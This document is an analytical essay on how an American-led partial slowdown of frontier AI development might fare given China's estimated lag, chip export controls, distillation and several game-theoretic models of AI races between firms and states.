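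Chinese companies have also made advances of their own. DeepSeek invented a way to reduce the memory a model needs while running (MLA) and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute (GRPO). Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best public American models at building web pages when it came out in July 2026, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). American companies copy from Chinese ones too. Thinking Machines, an American company, used data from an earlier Kimi model to start one stage of training its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital.

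These advances show that Chinese companies could make some progress on their own, but not that they could advance the whole frontier at close to the present speed. Better evidence of that would be a Chinese model taking the overall lead, or Chinese companies keeping pace after American ones had shut them out.

A weak version of the second test may have begun. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, 祁 (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, points to three reasons why American models are pulling ahead again, namely tighter limits on chips, new defences against distillation, and American companies' growing use of their own models for AI research. If all three contributed, losing access to American models has set the followers back, but nobody can say by how much. The widely used ranking that prompted the commentary had also just switched to harder tests.

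### How far behind China is

How long the coalition could pause without losing its lead depends on how long China would need to reach the present American level. Most published estimates instead measure how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. The two figures are the same only if both sides advance at the same speed.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April with a method that treats models like students sitting an exam. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

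p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

which is 50 per cent when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, some of them unpublished, and so put all the models on one scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, it looked only two months behind.

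Epoch AI's index rests on a similar idea. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) used it to place Kimi K3 and compared the result with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that gives more weight to everyday coding and agent tasks. The blogger also projected the trends to estimate when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026.

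| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models, Epoch AI's index | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 16 benchmarks | About 8 |
| Chhabra of Anthropic, July 2026 | Average across models | 6 to 9 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
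| scaling01, July 2026 | Forecast of time needed to match Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 11 |

Only the forecast in the last row measures the lead in the sense that matters for a pause, and it is about twice as long as the backward-looking figure for Kimi K3 on the same index. But it may overstate the lead in some dangerous skills. In July, the British and American government institutes tested how well models could turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. Two months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which meant China had needed only about five months to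 catch up in this area.

The newest ranking, by contrast, shows a wider gap. According to 祁, it places the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, twelfth in the world with 47 points, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is 28 per cent lower, whereas China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had put the gap at around 3 per cent in October. Neither percentage can be converted into a lag in months. Much of the difference between them must come from the choice of tests, since the same Kimi model ranked fourth under the previous version of the Artificial Analysis index.

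The gap between public models was about seven or eight months up to the middle of 2026, and it may have grown since. The leading American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead is longer. A coalition could count on that extra time only if those models stayed secure.

Anthropic's *2028* projects a much larger lead over China, of 12 to 24 months, which the United States and its allies could "lock in" by 2028 if they stop chip smuggling, close foreign data centres to Chinese developers, tighten controls on chip-making equipment and suppress distillation. The paper contrasts this future with one in which governments do nothing more and China catches up. The measures would also protect Anthropic's business.

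Independent estimates make the lower end plausible. The gap on Epoch AI's index has previously reached 14 months. In April 2026, Epoch AI's researchers thought it was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and might widen, because American companies were building enormous data centres while export controls held China back. They were less sure about later years. A lead of 24 months would be far longer than any on record.

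Part of Anthropic's projection also assumes that the United States keeps developing AI at full speed. The paper argues that a lead will grow by itself as the best models help to build better ones. A coalition that paused would lose that effect, while an outsider could still use its own models for research. MiniMax says that one of its models has already helped in its own training. The measures against smuggling, renting and distillation would still help during a pause, because they slow the follower directly.

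### What chip-producing states could narrow

The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control most of what goes into an advanced AI chip. Together, they could limit the supply of new chips, chipmaking machines and the servicing those machines need. They could also require data centres to check who is renting their chips, which would block the quickest way for states outside the agreement to use capacity left idle by a slowdown. If China remained short of chips, it would benefit less from extra engineers and investment. It would also benefit less from distillation, which still takes substantial computing power to train the new model.

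Distillation itself would be harder to stop. Chhabra said in July that Anthropic was closing accounts "on the order of millions" a week, which shows how much effort the company is making and how easily the accounts come back. According to Interconnects, a complete block is almost impossible while companies sell access to their best models, and restricting chips would be far more effective. A company could keep its strongest model for its own use or for selected customers, but it would lose the income from selling the model more widely.

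The coalition could keep its own companies from publishing new weights and methods, but it could not recall those already published or prevent Chinese companies from releasing theirs. Democratic governments could not easily stop researchers from emigrating, though they could pay them to work on alignment instead. The chips already in China would stay there, and Chinese factories become more likely to catch up over time, so export controls would be more effective in supporting a pause of a year or two than MIRI's halt of several decades.

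## How the size of a lead affects the risks developers take

The examples so far have given each developer a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe. But a developer may take more risks when a rival is close behind, for instance by cutting its tests short. If so, a partial agreement could do harm even if the coalition stayed ahead throughout. Catch-up and leakage would shrink the coalition's lead, so its members would hurry, and the outsider would hurry too because it saw a chance to win.

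OpenAI says in its Charter that it fears the last stage of development will become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). The best-known formal version of the argument is *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which appeared in a journal in 2016.

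### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

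Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the runner-up, since that is its chance of success, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s − Δ is no larger than (1 − e)s, which is the same as

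s ≤ Δ/e

The leader takes as many precautions as this limit allows. Its safety level is the margin divided by the enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1.

When enmity is 0.8, a leader with a wide margin of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of disaster. With a narrow margin of 0.2, it chooses 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent. If it kept its safety level at 0.75 despite the narrow margin, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.55. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.55 to the runner-up, against 0.15 for losing. The leader therefore lowers its own safety level until the runner-up would no longer gain by undercutting it.

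In this model, leakage raises the outsider's capability, which narrows the margin. The margin also narrows if the leader pauses without using the time to make its systems safer. But s measures how much a developer slows down to take precautions, so the model supports using a lead to improve safety. The model doesn't include time, so it can't settle whether a leader should use the lead now or save it for later.

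### More teams, more enmity and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also derived the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities that the teams might turn out to have. Their formulas give these figures when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
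| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity raises the risk because it makes losing worse for each team. Extra teams usually raise it because they narrow the gap between the top two. That gap averages μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so in this example it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

Teams are most careful when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win them the race. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. When enmity is low and corner-cutting is a big advantage, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their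 own.

The size of the lead affects the leader's choice only when the teams know how large it is. A team that knows only its own capability chooses c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, whether its nearest rival is close or far behind. This matters for AI because estimates of the lead vary widely, and a developer's precautions depend on the lead it thinks it has, which may be quite different from the real one.

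The model also makes several strong assumptions. The winner takes the whole prize, and only the winner's precautions matter. The race is run only once, so nobody can learn from an early accident or come back in a later round. Capabilities never change, which rules out the spread of AI through copying and hiring. Each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, although customers or regulators may reward a company for making its models safer.

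### When the leader might not win

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, the chance that the state with the higher score wins is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where d is the difference in scores and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a difference of 0.2, the state in front wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 88 per cent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit the front-runner always wins, and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

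More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises a competitor's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether rivals are safer knowing each other's capabilities. States that learn they are far apart will compete less hard, while those that learn they are close will cut their precautions drastically. In the paper's main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

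Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as researchers become more certain of how to finish. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending far more to build the bomb quickly. If fast, predictable progress is the sign of a decisive race, the AI race in late 2026 is probably more decisive, and so more dangerous, than it was a few years ago.

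States may also hurry because they wrongly believe they are behind. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. This example illustrates the model well but is a weak test of it, because the cases were chosen to fit the model and the number of missiles a state builds is little evidence of how safely it builds them.

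They also find that the race is more dangerous if the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, as they would if both sides tested dangerous systems along the way. Each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer, and the loser is often the less careful of the two. The same logic applies to AI if a system that isn't the first of its kind can still cause a catastrophe.

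### When the laggard takes the risks

Narrowing the gap can reduce the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states deciding when to deploy a technology they don't yet know how to make safe. If they are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it gambles on an unsafe version because that is its best chance of winning. In that case, catching up lowers the risk to both states because the laggard no longer has to gamble.

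On this account, leakage does the most harm when it turns a competitor with no chance of winning into a contender. Leakage that brings an existing contender level with the leader might even make things safer. This is a reason to worry more about a third state acquiring an AI industry from scratch than about China gaining a few months, provided the third state is hostile enough to gamble.

The size of the gap also affects whether the two sides can make a deal. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return for the leader's other discoveries. When the reward for being first is high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is very far behind cannot threaten to start racing again, so the leader has little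 reason to keep sharing. A laggard that is close behind presumably has too good a chance of winning to drop out of the race.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a similar warning from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that arms control would be "extremely unstable" if the race was tight. So if a coalition lets its lead shrink, an outsider that was far behind may become more able to demand a deal, or one that was already close may become less willing to accept one.

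### How the number of developers matters

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model resources instead of capability. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. In their model, if the same total is spread over more companies, more of it goes into speed, so the first very capable AI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of companies, they all keep racing even though each expects to be worse off for building the AI. A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026).

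If all the companies are otherwise alike, engineers and money should therefore do less harm when they join one established foreign company than when they are spread over five new ones. In the model, when there are few companies, giving each of them more resources can make the result safer, because they can pursue both speed and safety. Chip controls take resources away, which slows companies down but may leave them with less for precautions.

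Other models suggest that close rivals need not race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three equal companies during the period when AI does more and more of the research on AI. The model uses inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all follow the same rule on how much computing power goes into research, the period lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 4 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the scenario and aren't forecasts.

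If every company publishes its findings at once, nobody has a lead, yet the companies slow down to the same pace as under the common rule, because going faster would not put any of them in front. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, teams with no lead take no precautions, because a team can still win by cutting corners. Real companies publish late and hold things back, as Gan acknowledges, so they are somewhere between the two cases. Competition can even make companies wait too long, according to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), because each would like the others to find out first whether a new system is safe.

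### Do leaders spend a wide margin on safety?

All these models assume that a developer with a comfortable lead will use it to take precautions. The closest thing to a direct test is the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Pairs of people played a race of at least five rounds. In each round, they chose between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half steps and earned them more money. Unsafe moves also raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

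The researchers had predicted that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they were not. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 players and found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, but this result narrowly reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit everyone.

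Companies' behaviour is better evidence that competition reduces care than that a comfortable lead increases it. Some of the American companies that weakened their pledges to pause did so because competitors might not pause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites complaints by OpenAI employees in 2024 that the company had "failed" its first safety test. It also notes that OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, its only team for controlling future superhuman systems. OpenAI was among the leaders at the time but had strong competitors, so these decisions could reflect pressure from rivals or the company's own priorities.

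Some evidence, however, is consistent with the view that being ahead makes companies more careful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the most advanced developers and have the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. But they are also richer than most of the others and publish more about what they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence on whether leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

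The Manhattan Project suggests that a large lead may not make developers more careful. Fear of a German bomb was a major reason for the project's haste, yet it kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, according to an account by Daniel Ellsberg that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite. By then the United States had a very wide lead. Habit, deadlines and the wish to see the technology work may keep people hurrying after they no longer have a rival.

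### Whose margin an agreement changes

A company can have a narrow lead even when its country has a wide one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with one another, and they are often much closer to each other than to any Chinese company. An agreement between them would narrow the lead over China, but it would also remove the competition that each of them has most reason to fear.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues can be used to compare the benefit of a partial agreement with the harm from leakage. Suppose that enmity is 0.8, that company A leads company B by 0.1, and that a foreign outsider is 0.5 behind A. With no agreement, A's closest rival is B, so A chooses a safety level of only 0.125 and the chance of disaster is 87.5 per cent. If A and B agree to act as one team, their closest rival is the outsider, 0.5 behind, and the risk falls to 37.5 per cent. Leakage that strengthened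 the outsider by 0.2 would raise the risk to 62.5 per cent, which is still well below the risk without an agreement. Leakage would have to exceed 0.4 before the agreement made disaster more likely than having no agreement.

Without company B, A would have its 0.5 margin from the start. Slowing down would bring no such gain, and the same leakage would raise the risk from 37.5 to 62.5 per cent. The argument about narrow leads is therefore much stronger against restraint by a single dominant developer than against an agreement between close competitors.

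A binding agreement would also stop its members from reducing their precautions as their lead shrank, unless they withdrew. In the earlier example of a leader with a margin of 0.2, suppose an agreement holds the leader's safety level at 0.75. The outsider now wins with a safety level just under 0.55, and the chance of disaster is about 45 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the unrestrained race. The outsider can take more precautions and still win because the leader is no longer cutting its own.

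By its own reckoning, the coalition would do much worse in this outcome, getting about 0.11 instead of 0.25, because a rival would have won. The lower risk also depends on the outsider using its easier position to be more careful, and on its precautions working as well as the coalition's. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines more directly whether a rival would ease off, using a game in which companies choose their speed over time.

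## Whether rivals slow down when one side does

Whether a partial agreement causes positive or negative leakage depends partly on how rivals respond to the coalition's restraint. In January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI voiced support soon after Amodei called for pacing in September, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. But an offer to slow down if everyone else does commits a company to very little. Several recent models are about when a rival would have its own reasons to slow down.

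### A rival that slows down once it is level

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed rate, g, that is less than full speed. A disaster can happen at any time, but only while the more advanced company is beyond what safety research can handle, and it becomes more likely the further ahead of safety research that company gets. A disaster ends both companies' profits for good. Until then, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

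The outcome depends on how dangerous it is for both to race. The paper measures this with an "effective hazard", h, the constant rate of disaster that would cost the companies as much as the changing rate they would really face. An outcome is stable if neither company can gain by changing course alone:

- Pacing by both is stable if h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)
- Racing by both is stable if h ≤ (1 − g)α

In one of the paper's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the two limits on h are 0.5 and 1. If h is below 0.5, the risk is too small to make either company hold back. If h is above 1, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Between the limits, each company wants to do what the other does. When h is 0.9, two level companies get 0.40 each (as a multiple of their current profits) if they pace together and 0.345 each if they race. A leader that slows while its rival keeps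 racing gets 0.340. The loss of 0.005 is small, but it is enough to stop a company from slowing if it expects no response.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because companies then give up less speed by staying safe. If g rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

Even when pacing is stable, a company that is behind does not slow down at once. It keeps racing until it catches up with the leader, and then both advance at the speed of safety research. This catch-up involves no leakage, and in the model it adds no danger because only the most advanced system can cause a disaster. The leader accepts losing its lead because it expects the rival to slow down once it catches up. So if a coalition slowed down and China was still racing a few months later, the coalition could not conclude that China would never slow down.

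Companies that are level with each other pause if they are slightly beyond the safety threshold, but race if they are far beyond it. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the systems they have already built remain unsafe until safety research catches up. If they are only slightly beyond the threshold, the wait is short, and afterwards they can keep growing without risk. If they are far beyond it, they would have to go a long time without growing, and a disaster might well strike before the wait was over, so they would rather take the profits from racing while they can. Each further step also adds no more risk than the one before. A rival is therefore most likely to respond to restraint early on, before the companies have got far ahead of safety research.

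### Hidden progress and distrust

A company can also develop a model internally long before the public sees it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this as a fixed delay, L, before a rival can observe progress. A company that breaks an understanding to slow down can race unseen for that time and gain a lead of L × (1 − g), where g is the rival's speed as a fraction of full speed. If g is 0.5 and the delay is six months, the rival is three months of full-speed work behind when it finds out. Racing in response doesn't undo that lead.

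If the hazard is low, pacing is unstable however short the delay. If the hazard is high enough, pacing can survive any delay. At levels in between, pacing can last only if the delay is below a certain limit. Whenever there is any delay, it is also possible that both sides race. External evaluators working inside a company could shorten the delay, but a state that hasn't joined an agreement has no obligation to let them in.

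*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, examines trust between companies in a race where a company that stops cannot start again. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, both stop by a certain point. A company that stops at that point knows that its rival will see this and will prefer stopping to going on alone. If each company would learn only very slowly that the other had stopped, both may race for ever, which makes disaster certain.

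Suppose, in the model, that each company suspects its rival might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes, even if neither is that type. If trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race for ever. In between, either outcome is possible, and faster detection may at first make an early stop less likely, because a company that will soon know whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and see.

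### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In their model, two states each choose once, either to race or to pause. If both make the same choice, the state in front wins with probability

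P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. The formula is the same as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, and a small σ means a decisive race. A state that races against a pausing rival gains an extra 0.15 of capability, but if it wins, its system has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

A safe win is worth 1 to a state, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. W is the winner's advantage, so if W is 1, the loser gets nothing.

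Suppose that the states are level, W is 1, σ is 0.1 and C is 3. If the rival pauses, a state that also pauses has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.50. If it raced instead, it would win 82 per cent of the time, but each win would be worth only 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40, so racing is worth 0.33, less than pausing.

If the rival races, pausing does not pay. The pausing state wins only 18 per cent of the time, and in the other 82 per cent it bears the risk of the rival's system, so pausing is worth −0.19. Racing is worth −0.03. The formulas give these results for other values of C:

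| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Rival pauses: value of pausing | Rival pauses: value of racing | Rival races: value of pausing | Rival races: value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than losing the race, as a multiple of how much worse losing is than winning. A state level with its rival should answer a pause with a pause if C is above about 1.6, and should pause even if the rival keeps racing if C is above about 8.9. Many people would put C far above 1.6 for extinction, but a government that saw defeat as almost as bad as extinction might not.

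These limits depend heavily on σ. If it doubles to 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then wins less reliably. Nobody knows the right value for AI. Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly believe losing control of AI would do serious harm, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. These are good evidence that researchers and the public are concerned, but they don't reveal much about how much a government would give up to avoid the danger.

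A rival may also keep racing when the leader pauses. With a lead of 0.3 and C at 3, the state in front should pause whatever its rival does, while the one behind should race even if the leader pauses. The rival then wins 18 per cent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 2.7 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race. This large reduction comes from the generous assumption that a state can pause and still win with a perfectly safe system. A pause in the model is therefore closer to very careful pacing than to a halt.

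### Racing however large the catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Two states are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. If V is the value of the system, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each state, I the cost of deployment, and S the follower's share of the benefits, their payoffs are

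Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two. The state therefore deploys as soon as V reaches I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

For example, suppose that V is 100, π is 0.8, D is 1,000, I is 10 and the winner takes everything. The leader's payoff is 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 and the follower's is −200, so leading is better by 70 even though both sides lose. If D were 10,000, the payoffs would be −1,930 and −2,000, and the difference would still be 70. Tan calls the range of V in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". When D is 1,000, it runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and the top of the range rises with D.

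D matters again if a state thinks its rival is less careful. Suppose the state expects its own system to be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Leading is then better by 170 when D is 1,000, and by 1,070 when D is 10,000. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium". The more a state fears a catastrophe, the more eager it is to deploy before a rival it distrusts. A limited accident could therefore speed up the race, although many people expect one to make governments more cautious.

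The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If both states in the example could wait, each would get 0, which is much better than −130. Each would then prefer to wait if the other waited and to deploy if the other was about to deploy, like the states in Roussel and colleagues' model when C is 3. Tan acknowledges the difference, contrasting the paper with a RAND model in which players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable. Tan's model starts with the race under way and the rival already accelerating.

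### What stops companies from slowing down

Gan splits the pressure to hurry into three parts. Each of three companies chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and the rest goes to serving customers. If nobody causes a catastrophe, every company keeps a basic value and one also wins a commercial prize. A year's head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5, so a company a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if all three were level.

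A company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by enough to make up for what the company loses by waiting. When all three race, it must reduce it by about 8.3 percentage points:

| Reason for hurrying | Reduction in hazard needed per month of delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Discounting: later profits are worth less | 0.25 |
| Shared hazard: each company counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds | 0.50 |
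| Contest: delay lowers its chance of the prize | 7.5 |

A common rule for all three would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 points, because nobody falls behind and the rule counts the whole hazard.

Competition for the prize therefore seems to account for nearly all the pressure. But Gan inferred the figure of 7.5 rather than measuring it, by assuming that racing companies put half their computing power into research and setting the strength of the contest at whatever level would explain that. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the month needs to reduce the hazard by only 1.7 points, and the contest accounts for about one of those.

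The contest and the shared hazard reinforce each other. Removing the contest alone would cut the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, and removing the shared-hazard problem alone would cut it to 33 per cent.

The paper also calculates what happens if one company slows down and the other two are free to respond:

| Research share of the restrained company | Research share its rivals choose | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had the same limit |
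|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In the model, rivals slow down a little when one company does, so leakage is negative, and one company's restraint achieves 27 to 30 per cent of what a common rule would. A common rule would bring the risk down to 4 per cent if companies also used a quarter of their computing power for safety. A voluntary promise by all three companies to slow down would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again. The White House accord would not slow the race in the model either.

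The rivals might also speed up, depending on the size of the prize. When one company drops back, each of the others has a better chance of winning and therefore more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But the contest between them is now closer to even, so a month's lead does more to decide it, which is a reason to hurry. For small amounts of restraint, rivals slow down if

prize / basic value > N(N − 2)

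where N is the number of companies, and speed up if the ratio is smaller. With three companies the prize must be worth more than three times the basic value. Gan sets it at exactly three times, so a slight slowdown by one company has no effect on the others, and only a large one makes them slow down.

### An opponent certain to race

The leakage argument usually assumes that the outsider will race no matter what the coalition does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but take no position on whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race. They revise the payoffs in their game to account for the dangers of racing and for doubts about whether the winner could dominate the loser. In the revised game, each state gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

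With these payoffs, a state gains nothing by racing against an opponent that holds back. Against one that races, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Even so, racing may be the wrong choice, because human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, and the payoffs don't reflect that.

They also consider it unrealistic to be certain that an opponent will race. A state that races may convince its opponent that racing is necessary and mutual restraint impossible, which makes the prediction self-fulfilling. A state that holds back leaves room for an agreement, and can also threaten sanctions or sabotage if the opponent races. In July 2025 they argued that no real race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers moved freely between countries and many leading models were open. Some of this evidence has since weakened,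 as fewer researchers are moving to the United States and Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to its best models.

The models differ on what to do if the opponent is certain to race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader should still slow down for a while if the hazard is high enough. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state level with its rival should pause if C is above 8.9. In Tan's model, such a state should never hold back for fear of the catastrophe, however large.

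The papers differ mainly on what one side can achieve alone. For Tan, a follower that waits achieves nothing, because an equally dangerous system arrives at the same time anyway. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that pauses gives safety research time to advance, because the most advanced system doesn't improve until the rival catches up. In Roussel and colleagues' account, the pausing state can even win with a safe system.

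*Cooperating against Catastrophe* fits the United States and China better as long as the American lead lasts, because an American slowdown would delay the next dangerous system by at least part of that lead. Tan's model is a better fit for two American companies a few weeks apart, since one company's restraint would hardly delay anything.

### A third developer outside the deal

Most of these calculations have only two players. When both agree to pause, nobody is outside the agreement, so the success of a moratorium in the model of Roussel and colleagues applies to a worldwide agreement rather than a partial one. A partial agreement is more like one player slowing down alone. But if both would otherwise race, the other is already at full speed and can't respond by speeding up. The models therefore rule out positive leakage by construction, so they can't be evidence that it would be small.

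In Gan's model, rivals can speed up when one company slows down, because companies that spend half their computing power on research can raise that share. A rival slows down in response to a little restraint only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the basic value, where N is the number of companies. With five companies, the prize must be worth more than 15 times the basic value. With two, the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down, and a two-player model can therefore miss the case in which outsiders speed up.

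The three companies can also represent a partial agreement if two of them keep to the 0.06 per cent research share and the third is free to choose its own. By a rough calculation from Gan's formulas, the outsider cuts its research share from 50 to about 4 per cent, since it has no close rival, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 17 per cent. The partial agreement would therefore make the world much safer than no agreement, but the outsider would win the prize about 86 per cent of the time.

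This result is probably too favourable for an agreement between states. The model assumes that the three companies are equally dangerous and that no chips, engineers or investment move from the restrained companies to the free one. A government outside the agreement might also want a large lead for military reasons and keep racing even with nobody behind it. Gan says the model leaves out foreign rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) covers rivalry between countries and includes copying. In it, the follower learns from the leader but has less to learn as the gap closes, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its lead alone would suggest.

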